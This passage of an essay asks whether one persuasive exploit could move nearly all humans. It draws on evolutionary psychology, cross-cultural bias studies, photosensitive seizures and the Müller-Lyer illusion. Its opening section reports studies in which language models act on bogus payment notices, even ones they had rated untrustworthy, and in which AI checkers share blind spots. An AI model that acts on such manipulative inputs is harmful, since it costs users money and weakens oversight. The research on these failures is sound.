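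An experiment on AI systems shows how hard it can be to resist false messages while still acting on genuine ones. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models with false notices, such as bogus demands for payment, and genuine notices from the same fictional organisations. A user then asked the model to act, using simulated tools for tasks such as sending money. One model, Qwen3-14B, acted on 99 per cent of the false notices and all of the genuine ones, so it offered almost no protection. Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 29 per cent of the false notices and 89 per cent of the genuine ones. When given a warning about misinformation, it acted on only 7 per cent of the false notices, but also on only 48 per cent of the genuine ones. With equal numbers of false and genuine notices, the warning would block nearly two legitimate actions for every harmful one it prevented.

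Even when the models had rated a notice untrustworthy, they carried out the harmful request in 27 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Anyone relying on a model as a checker would therefore need to test its actions as well as its ratings. These notices targeted machines, so a model that avoids them might still miss an exploit aimed at people.

A checker is also of little use if it has the same blind spots as the people it protects or the other checkers. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of exploits, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent. If they always miss the same ones, the second checker adds nothing. Overlap is therefore harmful among checkers, although it limits what a campaign can do when the same people resist every argument.

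Today's language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the overlap, but a shared exploit would be tempting in the same way. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Inputs designed to mislead one AI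 model often mislead others too.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasting. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

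Spiro also looked for signs that the models had picked up human biases from their training data. On questions settled before ChatGPT appeared, so that forecasters couldn't have copied it, people's tendency to forecast too high or too low on each topic closely matched the models'. But the comparison covered only five topics, and the match disappeared on later questions, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds up, models trained on human writing may not protect people well against flaws that humans share.

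A second model can still catch errors that the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a language model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the best outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being better at finding errors rather than from its being different.

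For questions of value, a checker could also be too different from us. A machine without the human flaw that an exploit relies on would be safe from that exploit, but a machine that cared about nothing humans care about would also be unmoved by good reasons for kindness, so its rejection of a moral argument would tell us very little. Its builders would have to leave out the flaw and keep the human values, and an exploit that also works on them could mislead them about which is which.

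Even if somebody builds a good checker, it would help only if people had it and trusted it before they met the exploit. Language models can already talk people into conspiracy theories, as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports, but no comparable checker has yet earned public trust on questions of value. A checker could earn trust on questions that people can verify for themselves, such as whether a proof works or a forecast came true. That record would be less reassuring about ethics, where there may be no such tests.

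People would find it hardest to trust a checker when they most needed it. If an exploit has already convinced someone, a checker that disagrees looks faulty to them. If the checker gives reasons, they have to judge those reasons with the same mind that the exploit misled. If they simply defer to the checker, whoever controls it could manipulate them instead. A society could avoid part of this problem by agreeing in advance to delay any irreversible decision when the checker objects. But people disconnect smoke alarms that go off too often, and they would have little patience with a checker that objected to half of all good arguments.

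## How alike human minds are

Whether one idea could move nearly all humans depends on how alike people are in ways that a persuader could use. Yudkowsky draws humanity as a single dot in mind design space based on an argument from evolutionary biology. The argument gives good reason to think that people share their basic mental machinery, but much weaker reason to think that this machinery responds equally strongly or has the same faults in everyone.

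### Why complex machinery has to be shared

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) tried to explain how people can differ so much genetically and still have a common human nature. Their argument is about complex adaptations, sets of parts that natural selection has fitted together to do a job, such as the eye and, they think, the mechanism behind sexual jealousy. Building one takes many genes, often hundreds or thousands, and sexual reproduction shuffles them, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. If two parents had genes for different designs, their children would get some of each and a working version of neither. So a complex adaptation can last only if nearly everyone has nearly all the genes for it.

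Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, people inherit each one independently, and the adaptation fails if any is missing. If half the population carries each gene, one person in 1,024 has all ten. If 90 per cent carry each gene, about 35 per cent of people have all ten, and if 99 per cent carry each, about 90 per cent do. If the adaptation needs more genes, each has to be even more common for the same share of people to have the full set.

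| Share of people who carry each gene | Have all of 10 genes | Have all of 100 genes | Have all of 1,000 genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost nobody | almost nobody |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost nobody |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A person with all ten genes would rarely pass on the full set. In a simple model, a child copies each gene, or the lack of it, from one parent or the other at random. If half the population carries each gene, a child of someone with all ten and a randomly chosen partner has about a 1 in 18 chance of inheriting them all. Genes close together on a chromosome could be inherited together, but Tooby and Cosmides knew of no evidence that a hundred genes with related functions had ever become linked this way in humans.

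Natural selection would also favor each of the ten genes only weakly, because only one in 512 of its carriers would have the other nine, so it would hardly ever help them. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) explains how complex adaptations evolve anyway. A gene that is useful by itself spreads until almost everyone has it. A second gene that depends on the first is then useful to almost everyone who carries it, so it spreads too, and a third can build on both. By the time dozens of genes work together, everyone has the adaptation except a few people in whom a single mutation has broken it.

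One reader objected that the first gene need not be nearly universal before the second can spread. If a fifth of the population has the first gene, the second helps a fifth of its carriers, which may be enough for it to spread if it doesn't harm the rest. That is a fair point about two genes, but a gene that needed nine others, each carried by 20 per cent of the population, would help only about one carrier in two million.

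Yudkowsky concludes that people differ the way birds of one species do, where some have slightly smoother feathers but all have wings. He thinks Einstein's brain must have had nearly the same design as a village idiot's. He points out that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise. Yudkowsky was warning readers not to assume that artificial minds are like human ones, but the same reasoning implies that a persuader who understands one human mind knows a great deal about the rest.

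Men and women are an exception, since their bodies differ in many coordinated ways. Tooby and Cosmides explain that both sexes still carry almost all the genes for both designs, and that a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. Other switches could in principle divide people into mental types, some immune to a trick that works on the rest. Tooby and Cosmides expect such switches to be rare, because a person who can adjust to circumstances usually does better than one whose character was fixed at conception.

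Mental machinery is unlikely to differ from one nation to another. Tooby and Cosmides cite estimates that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8 per cent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7 per cent between "races". If a whole country resisted an exploit, the reason would probably be its language, schools or history.

### The same parts at different strengths

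The argument from shuffled genes shows that nearly everyone has a given mechanism, but not how strong it is in each person. Everyone may be capable of pity, yet one reader of a charity appeal gives away a week's wages while another gives nothing. Tooby and Cosmides expect this kind of variation throughout the mind. Every healthy person has a stomach, but stomachs differ in size and acidity. Likewise, people with the same mechanism for aggression may differ in how easily they are provoked.

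This protects people less if a persuader can make a message stronger. Suppose that each person is moved once a message reaches a certain strength, and that these thresholds follow a bell curve. A message as strong as the average threshold moves half the population. A message one standard deviation stronger (a measure of how widely the thresholds spread) moves 84 per cent, and one three standard deviations stronger moves 99.9 per cent. Variation in degree would then mean only that a persuader needs a stronger message to move nearly everyone. But many messages can't be made stronger without limit. A charity appeal with pictures of fifty crying children might raise less money than an appeal with a picture of one.

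A few people may lack a mechanism entirely. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay mentioned face blindness, the inability to recognise people by their faces. The reader had heard that it might affect 2 per cent of the population and had gone largely unnoticed because those who have it find other ways to tell people apart. A trick that depended on a familiar face would not work on them, though perhaps nobody would know this beforehand.

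It can be hard to tell who is vulnerable, because people can share a weakness that nothing has yet triggered. Tooby and Cosmides point out that someone who has never had cause for jealousy may never have felt it, even though the mechanism is there and would respond to the right evidence.

The argument is about adaptations, but an exploit works through a flaw, and whether nearly everyone has a particular flaw depends on where it comes from. Some flaws are by-products of a design that everyone has. Humans can choke, for example, because food and air pass through the same part of the throat. Other flaws come from small genetic differences, which Tooby and Cosmides compare to thousands of tiny injuries scattered at random through each brain. These flaws differ from person to person, so an exploit that works on nearly all humans would have to rely on a by-product of the shared design.

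Genetic variety protects people against disease. Parasites breed quickly and adapt to the proteins of the body they live in, so if everyone had the same proteins, a parasite that overcame one person's defences would overcome everyone's. Tooby and Cosmides think this is why sexual reproduction evolved. They imagine three houses with the same layout, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the others, but a burglar who finds a weak back door in one house can get into all three the same way. An exploit that depends on the layout of the mind is like the burglar, so variety in people's proteins would do little to stop it.

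A persuader can also learn faster than human minds can evolve. Yudkowsky told a reader that his principle does not apply to ideas or tools, because people can redesign many parts of them at once. A persuader could rewrite a failed message overnight, but Yudkowsky estimates that a useful gene takes a few hundred generations to spread through a population.

### Tests in many countries

Psychologists long assumed that human minds were much more alike than their measurements had shown. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticised researchers for testing people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies and describing the results as facts about humans. According to Cognition and Culture's *The weirdest people in the world?*, a summary of their review, these societies supply up to 80 per cent of study participants but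 hold only 12 per cent of the world's people. Henrich and his co-authors found that results often varied between populations, even for some visual illusions, and that WEIRD people were unusual on many measures. They asked researchers to be "less cavalier" about human nature.

Tooby and Cosmides could accept all of this, because they distinguish innate mechanisms from the psychology that develops from them in a particular place. But an exploit has to work on the developed psychology. A trick may fail in much of the world if it relies on a mechanism that every baby has but that upbringing strengthens in some countries and weakens in others. Tests on adults in many countries are therefore better evidence about shared exploits than the argument from genes.

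One such test repeated a 1979 study in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between gambles. They found, for example, that most people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but also preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice, someone who prefers the guaranteed 3,000 should also prefer the 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky explained the result with an alternative, prospect theory, in which people give extra weight to certainty. Their participants were students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, and at most 141 people answered any one question.

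Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. When they pooled the answers, 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions came out as they had in 1979. In each country, between 77 and 100 per cent did. Five of the six biases, including the preference for certainty, appeared in all 19 countries. The exception was the reflection effect, in which people who avoid risk when they stand to gain will gamble to escape a loss. It appeared in 73 per cent of tests.

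The results were impressively similar across countries, but varied more from person to person. About 47 per cent of choices fitted prospect theory and not the standard theory, and the most common number of such choices per person was five. Most of the effects (77 per cent) were also smaller than in the original 1979 study. People who already knew about loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, chose much as the others did. A persuader could expect to find these biases in any of the 19 countries, but couldn't rely on a particular bias to sway a particular person.

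In a larger study, *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked people to make imaginary choices about when to receive or pay money. The 13,629 participants came from 61 countries that together hold about 76 per cent of the world's population. Americans, for example, chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and people elsewhere chose between sums of similar value to them. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 19 according to how consistently they preferred to be paid early and to pay late. The average score ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but scores also varied widely within each country, and differences between countries accounted for at most 20 per cent of the variation.

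Preferring money now can be reasonable. In a country with very high inflation, $550 in a year may buy much less than $500 today, and the study found that people in such places discounted future gains much more steeply. Because that preference responds to the facts, it is a poor example of an exploitable flaw. The researchers therefore also tested for inconsistent choices. Someone might take $500 now over $550 in a year, but prefer $550 in two years to $500 in one year, although the extra wait is the same. The researchers call the pattern they found "globalizable (though not universal)". All five inconsistencies they tested appeared in every country, and differences between countries explained only 2 to 8 per cent of the variation. But only 54 per cent of participants showed any of the five, and the most common, discounting gains more steeply than losses, affected about 40 per cent.

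Other surveys suggest that countries differ more in the strength of such biases. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* mentions a 53-country study that found large differences in prospect theory's effects. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* describes a survey of students in 45 countries. The students' discounting varied greatly between countries and depended more on attitudes to time than on income or inflation.

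All these studies used ordinary questions about money, and nobody was trying to find the message that would sway the most people, so they can't rule out a more effective exploit. But the 2022 study shows that a bias can appear in all 61 countries tested and still leave a large share of the participants unaffected.

### One child in thousands

Photosensitive seizures are a more extreme case. On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed a Pokémon cartoon in which the screen flashed red and blue about 12 times a second for four seconds. An estimated 7 million children were watching. According to *Concern of Photosensitive Seizures Evoked by 3D Video Displays or Virtual Reality* (2020), 685 of them went to hospital, about one viewer in 10,000, and hospitals admitted 150. A study in Aichi prefecture put the rate of seizures at one in 5,000. Three-quarters of the children affected there had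 no history of epilepsy.

The flashes harmed few people, even though they act on a visual system that everyone has. Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visually sensitive seizures* that the flicker and patterns that cause seizures concentrate their energy at the frequencies to which human vision is most sensitive. In healthy people, images like these cause discomfort and a large increase in blood flow in the brain. A seizure can follow when many brain cells fire together across a large enough area of the visual cortex, and how large that area must be differs from person to person. The full mechanism is still unclear, but the people who have these seizures, up to one in 4,000, seem to have an unusually excitable visual cortex.

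The number of people an exploit affects depends on what counts as an effect. The same flashing images might make most viewers uncomfortable and send a handful to hospital. A political slogan could leave nearly everyone a little more suspicious of foreigners and turn a few people violent. Evidence that the slogan had some effect on everyone would not show that it could change everyone's mind.

A stronger stimulus doesn't necessarily affect nearly everyone either. Doctors test for photosensitivity by flashing a very bright lamp close to the patient's eyes and recording the brain's electrical activity. Only 0.3 to 8 per cent of people show an abnormal response, according to estimates in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, and most of those don't have a seizure. If most people's brains can damp down the response however bright the lamp is, it would be misleading to model their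 thresholds as a bell curve.

A flaw that harms only a small minority can still be worth exploiting if an attacker knows who has it. Fisher and colleagues report that in 2016 somebody sent a flashing image over Twitter to a journalist known to have epilepsy, who then had a seizure. In 2019 attackers posted similar images to the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter feed, where the images were more likely to reach vulnerable people than on television. Tailored persuasion similarly uses arguments chosen for the people they target.

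Flashes are easy to measure, so an outside check works well in this case. Software can scan a film for dangerous sequences without risking a seizure, because it has no visual cortex. After 1997, broadcasters limited the rate of flashes and how much of the screen they could cover, and *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that television seizures in Japan then became less common. But Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri (2026), in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society*, point out that phones, headsets and illuminated buildings now produce flashes that the people who wrote broadcasting codes did not anticipate. Writing such a code for ideas would be harder still, since nobody can define a dangerous argument by a simple measurement such as flash rate.

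### Biases that people learn

A persuader can exploit a bias that isn't innate. The £9.99 price tag works only on shoppers who have learned to read decimal numbers. Nobody is born with that skill, and a thousand years ago most people would have been immune to such a price tag. Today schools almost everywhere teach the same digits in the same order, so the trick could spread without any change in human genes.

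A common global culture could therefore create shared exploits that biology alone would not. If children everywhere grew up with the same lessons, films and games, they would pick up many of the same habits of attention and the same ideas about whom to trust. A persuader could then use one message instead of hundreds. Tooby and Cosmides similarly think that lasting circumstances adjust how readily mental mechanisms respond, so more uniform circumstances should make people more alike.

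Some of the similarity found in the cross-national studies may come from shared upbringing. In the 2020 study of gambles, 67 per cent of participants had been to university and the median age was 29. A young graduate in Belgrade may approach a question about probability more like a young graduate in Santiago than like an elderly farmer nearby. The survey of 45 countries had a similar weakness, because its participants outside the West were all economics or business students. These studies can't show how much of the agreement would remain among people with very different lives.

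Still, a common culture might make less difference than one would expect. In the 2022 study, differences between countries explained at most 20 per cent of the variation in how people discounted the future. If a global culture removed all those differences and changed nothing else, the standard deviation of scores would shrink by at most about a tenth. To make people much more alike, it would also have to reduce differences within countries, such as those in wealth, education and temperament. Discounting may be a poor guide to other biases, though. Reactions to a sacred symbol or a national insult probably differ far more between countries, so a common culture could change them far more.

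A long reflection would put people under some of these pressures. Participants who discussed the same questions for centuries, in a common language and with the same books and advisers, would come to share many assumptions. These shared assumptions would help them understand each other's arguments, but an argument that exploited one of them would also work on more of the participants.

### Why likeness is both a hope and a worry

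An early reader of Yudkowsky's essay on psychological unity guessed that he was preparing to argue for a morality that all humans share. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't, but the guess was a natural one. If everyone can feel pity and most people resent being cheated, they have something in common to reason from, and with better information and more time they might settle many of their moral disagreements. Agreement would be much less likely between humans and a machine that felt neither pity nor resentment.

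The likeness between human minds could also lead people into the same mistakes. Pity helps people agree that cruelty is wrong, but it can also lead them to give money to help one crying child in a photograph instead of fighting a disease that kills thousands of children nobody has photographed. An appeal that misled one kind person would probably mislead many others, because it would use a capacity their kindness depends on.

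The similarity of human minds makes their agreement less informative. Averaging many people's estimates tends to cancel out their individual errors, but not the errors they share. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, and everyone is equally accurate, the average of *n* people's estimates has an error variance of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of one person. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. With a correlation of only 0.2, the average estimate of all eight billion humans would be no more accurate than that of five people whose errors were independent. The calculation assumes that there is a right answer, which may not be true in ethics.

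As people became more alike, they would agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right. An objection from someone with a very different background might then be more useful than the agreement of another million people, provided the others took the objection seriously.

So it would be inconsistent to expect moral agreement because people are alike but dismiss shared exploits because people differ, without explaining why the likeness extends to values and not to flaws. One possible explanation is that pity is part of the common design, while most errors of judgement come from random differences between brains. People could then share their values and still catch one another's mistakes. The studies of money choices count somewhat against this explanation, since people's departures from the standard theory tend to go in the same direction across countries.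 But for any given mistake, many people in each country didn't make it and could point it out to those who did.

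## Illusions that persist after people know about them

Pointing out a mistake doesn't always stop people from making it. In an illusion that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889, two horizontal lines of equal length sit one above the other. The upper line has an outward-pointing arrowhead at each end. The lower line has two short strokes at each end that slant away from it, like the arms of a letter Y. The lower line looks clearly longer, even to people who know the lines are equal. This may be the most studied picture in psychology.

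People who measure the lines become confident that they are equal, but the lower line still looks longer. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes an experiment in which the line with arrowheads had to be about 28 per cent longer than the other before people saw the two as equal. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman advised people to learn to recognise the pattern and distrust their impression of it, which stops them from giving wrong answers even though the lines still look unequal.

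A mental process is *cognitively impenetrable* if its output doesn't change with what the person knows or believes. If judging length by eye is such a process, teaching everyone about the illusion would correct their beliefs, provided they remembered the lesson in time, but they would still see the lengths wrongly. Psychologists disagree about whether nearly everyone sees the illusion.

### Why the ruler doesn't help the eye

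The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered an explanation in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought the mind has specialised input systems for the five senses and language, and central systems that reason and decide what to believe. The central systems can draw on almost anything the person knows, while an input system can use only the signal it receives and a small stock of built-in assumptions about its own subject. Fodor often cited the Müller-Lyer illusion as evidence that input systems cannot use general knowledge.

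On this account, when someone looks at the figure again after measuring it, the visual system applies the same assumptions to the lines and strokes and again represents the lower line as longer. The central systems compare this result with the measurement and reject it. But the measurement can't reach the visual system, so the lower line still looks longer at the next glance. Fodor thought this arrangement made perception fast. A visual system that searched through everything a person knew before identifying a shape would be slow to spot a tiger. Input systems also work whether people want them to or not, which is why someone who understands English can't choose to hear an English sentence as meaningless noise.

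*Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (McCauley and Henrich, 2006) explains that Fodor also saw an advantage for science. If beliefs can't alter what people see, two physicists with opposing theories will see the same reading on a dial and can use it to help settle their dispute. The same barrier would limit a persuader. Convincing a whole country that the upper line was longer would not make it look longer, so every citizen would still have some evidence against what they had been told.

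In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), Pylyshyn defended a similar claim about a smaller part of vision. He was replying to a tradition that began in 1947, when the psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that people's needs and values shape perception down to its lowest levels. Bruner's paper inspired about 300 experiments over the next decade. Hungry people were more likely to see food, poor children overestimated the size of coins more than richer children did, and people took longer to recognise a black ace of hearts than a normal card.

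Pylyshyn agreed that knowledge affects what people take themselves to be looking at, but thought it could do so only before or after what he calls early vision, the stage that works out the shapes and surfaces in a scene. He argued that beliefs and wishes can't alter what early vision computes. Knowledge can affect which place or feature people attend to beforehand, and how they recognise or judge what they have seen afterwards. For example, to recognise Ms Jones across a street, a person has to see a face and decide that it is hers, and knowing that she is abroad this week could change that decision.

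His test for penetration is strict, because the change in perception has to make sense given what the person has come to believe. Interpreting a noise passes the test, since someone who learns that a neighbour is building a shed will take banging outside for hammering. The Müller-Lyer illusion fails because the lines still look unequal to someone who has learned that they are equal.

Magicians can work at both of the points where Pylyshyn allows knowledge to affect perception, by steering the audience's attention and by giving people false expectations about what they are seeing. Somebody who knows which hand to watch may therefore catch the trick. If a trick acted on early vision, explaining it would not help people resist it in the same way.

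### Reports that beliefs change what people see

Many psychologists rejected this view. In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2015) counted more than 160 papers since 1995 that reported direct effects of beliefs, desires, emotions or actions on what people see. According to these papers, wearing a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper, wanting an object makes it look closer, and reflecting on unethical acts makes the world look darker.

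Firestone and Scholl argue that none of these papers provides good evidence, because the same few mistakes recur. Experimenters usually have to ask people what they see, and the answers may reflect something other than perception. A student carrying a heavy backpack at the foot of a hill may call it steep without seeing it any differently, either because he guesses that the experimenter hopes to hear this or because he expects a hard climb. In other experiments, the pictures differ in more ways than the experimenter intended, so people may be responding to the shading of a photograph rather than to their beliefs about the person in it.

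Some of the effects are real but don't depend on knowledge. Frightened people open their eyes wider, which changes the light that reaches the visual system, just as closing them would. People also tend to see a familiar outline, such as the profile of a woman, as an object in front of a background. This doesn't happen when the picture is upside down, even if people know what it shows, so the likely cause is that the visual system has become more sensitive to contours people see often.

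These objections remove evidence that beliefs change perception, but they can't prove that beliefs never do. Firestone and Scholl offer a checklist for researchers who want to show a case where they do. The evidence about the Müller-Lyer illusion is firmer, because anyone with a pencil and a ruler can repeat the test. Even McCauley and Henrich, who disagree with Fodor about the illusion's origins, knew of nobody who had shown that a new belief quickly weakens it. Beliefs about clothes seem equally unable to change what people see. In *When stripes in clothes deceive*, people from two cultures saw a dress with horizontal stripes as thinner than an otherwise identical plain dress, although some believed that such stripes make the wearer look wider.

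### People who seemed not to see it

An illusion can persist in everyone who sees it, even after they know about it, and still not affect many other people. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits published a survey of nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, including groups from Illinois, Johannesburg, the Philippines and the Kalahari Desert. Each person saw 12 drawings of the Müller-Lyer figure, in which the lines differed in length by varying amounts, and said which line was longer. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, often gave the answer that agreed with the illusion, and many other groups did so much less often. The 46 San foragers from the Kalahari showed no detectable effect.

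The researchers suggested that people acquire the illusion, or at least a stronger form of it, by growing up among carpentered corners. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed a mechanism. The far corner of a room looks like an upright line with strokes splaying outwards along the ceiling and floor, while the near corner of a building looks like a line with arrowheads. People who live among such corners learn to treat the line with splayed strokes as further away. If two lines make images of the same length in the eye, the more distant one must be longer, so the visual system makes it look longer. Someone raised among round huts would not learn to do this.

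McCauley and Henrich used the survey against Fodor. They distinguish *synchronic* penetration, in which learning something changes what people see within seconds, from *diachronic* penetration, which takes weeks or more. Nobody can dispel the illusion quickly by learning about it, but they argue that what people see during their first two decades strongly affects how the figure looks to them as adults. Scientists from different backgrounds might then see different things, even if no argument could change what any of them saw. They also thought it plausible that most people in human history were not susceptible to the illusion.

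An illusion can be learned and still resist correction. If meaningless marks replace the middle letters of "went", an English reader at a distance may still see a complete word. Speakers of Arabic have a similar experience with Arabic text, but other people don't. In an experiment that Amir and Firestone describe, readers saw a sentence about a woman who went to the doctor for a wart on her foot, with the middle letters missing from both "went" and "wart". They reported seeing "west" in both places. They could see that word only because they had learned to read, but knowing what the sentence had to mean did not correct the illusion.

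### Guppies, cataracts and round houses

Dorsa Amir found the carpentry explanation exciting when she learned about it during her anthropology training, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*. She changed her mind after meeting Chaz Firestone, who co-wrote the attack on top-down effects. They now argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion comes from innate and very old features of vision.

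Some of their evidence comes from other animals. In one experiment, researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them a Müller-Lyer figure with equal lines. The fish went to the line that looks longer to people. Pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons also behave as if they see the illusion. Pet dogs in one British study did not, although they had always lived in houses full of right angles.

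Captive animals live among right angles too, and *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* mentions cages and aquariums as a general problem for research on vision. Amir and Firestone answer that the guppies grew up among gravel and plants in a tank with transparent walls. From inside, a fish could see only corners that pointed away from it, which might have taught it to see lines with splayed strokes as longer, but not to see lines with arrowheads as shorter. When researchers tested each kind of line against a plain one, the guppies' choices fitted both effects.

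Researchers tested the illusion on nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, who were born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye, and the children wore a patch over it for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, researchers showed them several versions of the figure. Each time, all nine picked the line that looks longer to other people. If they had been guessing, the chance of all nine picking that line would have been 1 in 512 for each version.

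Joseph Henrich, now writing with other colleagues, objected that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude and nobody knew how much the children could see early in life. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children are enough to test whether the illusion can occur at all without normal visual experience. Some of the children may have been able to tell light from dark or notice a hand moving close to their face, but this could hardly have taught them what the corners of rooms look like. Amir and Firestone also point to people blind from birth who feel the illusion when they trace raised lines with a finger, about as strongly as sighted people do. But Gregory studied a man who regained his sight after some fifty years of blindness and was largely free of such illusions. He was only one patient, though, and his vision may have been unusual in other ways after so long.

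The illusion doesn't need corners or straight lines either. It still works with semicircles in place of the slanting strokes, with only dots, and with pairs of faces that look towards or away from each other. The pattern could also come from scenes without buildings. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to measure distances in scenes of grass, trees and gentle slopes, then searched the images for lines arranged as in the figure. Lines with splayed ends were more likely to come from physically longer objects, and scenes with buildings gave the same result. Amir and Firestone leave open whether this explains the illusion. If it does, the visual system is making a reasonable inference that is wrong for this drawing.

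The researchers who ran the 1960s survey recorded several of its faults. Testers worked through interpreters and weren't always sure what participants had understood. One tester admitted that he felt an urge to correct people when he didn't expect their answers. The researchers also excluded participants whose answers looked confused or biased, including anyone who chose the illusory line every time. In some groups, this removed more than half the people. With everyone included, the Zulu participants would have scored closer to the Western groups.

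Susceptibility didn't closely match how much carpentry people lived around either. Only the Zulu and San participants lived mainly in round houses, and the Zulu scored slightly above average even after the exclusions. Bété farmers in the Ivory Coast, whose houses, doors and windows were rectangular, were among the least susceptible. Other researchers got contradictory results. In South Africa, rural Xhosa participants saw a stronger illusion than urban ones. In India in the early 1900s, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found the strongest illusion of all among the forest-dwelling Uralis and Sholagas. When Amir and Firestone reanalysed his figures, this group was reliably more susceptible than the Todas, an Indian herding people, but not than the English.

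All this makes it very unlikely that carpentry, or anything else peculiar to Western life, creates the Müller-Lyer illusion. It is weaker evidence about whether people's surroundings affect the illusion's strength. The cataract study recorded only which line each child chose, so it can't show whether the children saw the illusion as strongly as other people do.

Experience seems to affect the strength of some illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when surrounded by large circles than by small ones. de Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues found that the Himba, a semi-nomadic people in Namibia, experience it less strongly than English people. Later researchers found a stronger effect in Himba who had visited a town even once. However, Himba who visit towns may differ in other ways from those who don't, and those who went more often didn't see a stronger illusion. Wincza,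 Hartley and colleagues (2025) report that specific visual expertise makes people less susceptible to illusions. Learning to read apparently doesn't, according to a large controlled study described in PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*. A comparison of people in the United States and China, reported in Scientific American, found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion.

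### Circles or rectangles

The strongest recent evidence for cultural differences comes from other figures. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, compared people in the UK and US with people in a developing Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. One of the team's figures, the Coffer illusion, is a pattern of stripes that most Westerners see as rows of sunken rectangular panels, like those on a door, but it also contains circles. The team asked people what they saw and then whether they could see any other shapes. The percentages below come from blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025).

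| Participants | Saw only circles | Saw circles first, then rectangles | Saw rectangles first or only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Urban Namibian | 19% | 67% | about 14% |
| Rural Namibian | 48% | 48% | about 4% |

The difference between the British and American participants and the villagers is far larger than the differences between countries in choices about money. But neither answer is a mistake, because the rectangles and the circles are both in the picture. People who see only the rectangles miss shapes that are there, unlike people who look at the Müller-Lyer figure and see a difference in length that isn't. The groups may also have attended to different parts of the pattern, and attention is one of the two points at which Pylyshyn allows knowledge to affect vision. In the UK and US, 81 per cent of participants saw only rectangles even when the researchers asked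 about other shapes, but tracing a circle with a finger might have been enough to make them see it.

Some of the other figures are harder to explain this way. In the café wall illusion, staggered rows of dark and light tiles make the straight lines between them seem to slope. Kroupin and colleagues found large differences between groups in how they saw these lines. They also found differences in whether people see a partly hidden shape as continuing behind whatever covers it, which many researchers had assumed everyone does. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports that rural Namibians often failed to see what was obvious to people in the UK and US, and vice versa.

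Kroupin and colleagues present their results as evidence against Amir and Firestone. The results count against Amir and Firestone's broader guess that culture affects vision mainly at the margins, since seeing whether a line slopes is not marginal. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the Müller-Lyer illusion is innate, because some illusions could be innate and others learned.

The cause of the differences is also unclear. The researchers suggest exposure to right angles, and one villager who saw the circles in the Coffer figure called them houses, which fits the round huts of traditional Himba villages. But people in the Namibian town, who lived among more rectangular buildings, answered much more like the villagers than like the British and Americans. Schooling or familiarity with printed pictures could also matter, and their effects can't be separated from those of architecture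 using the percentages.

### What a persuader could do

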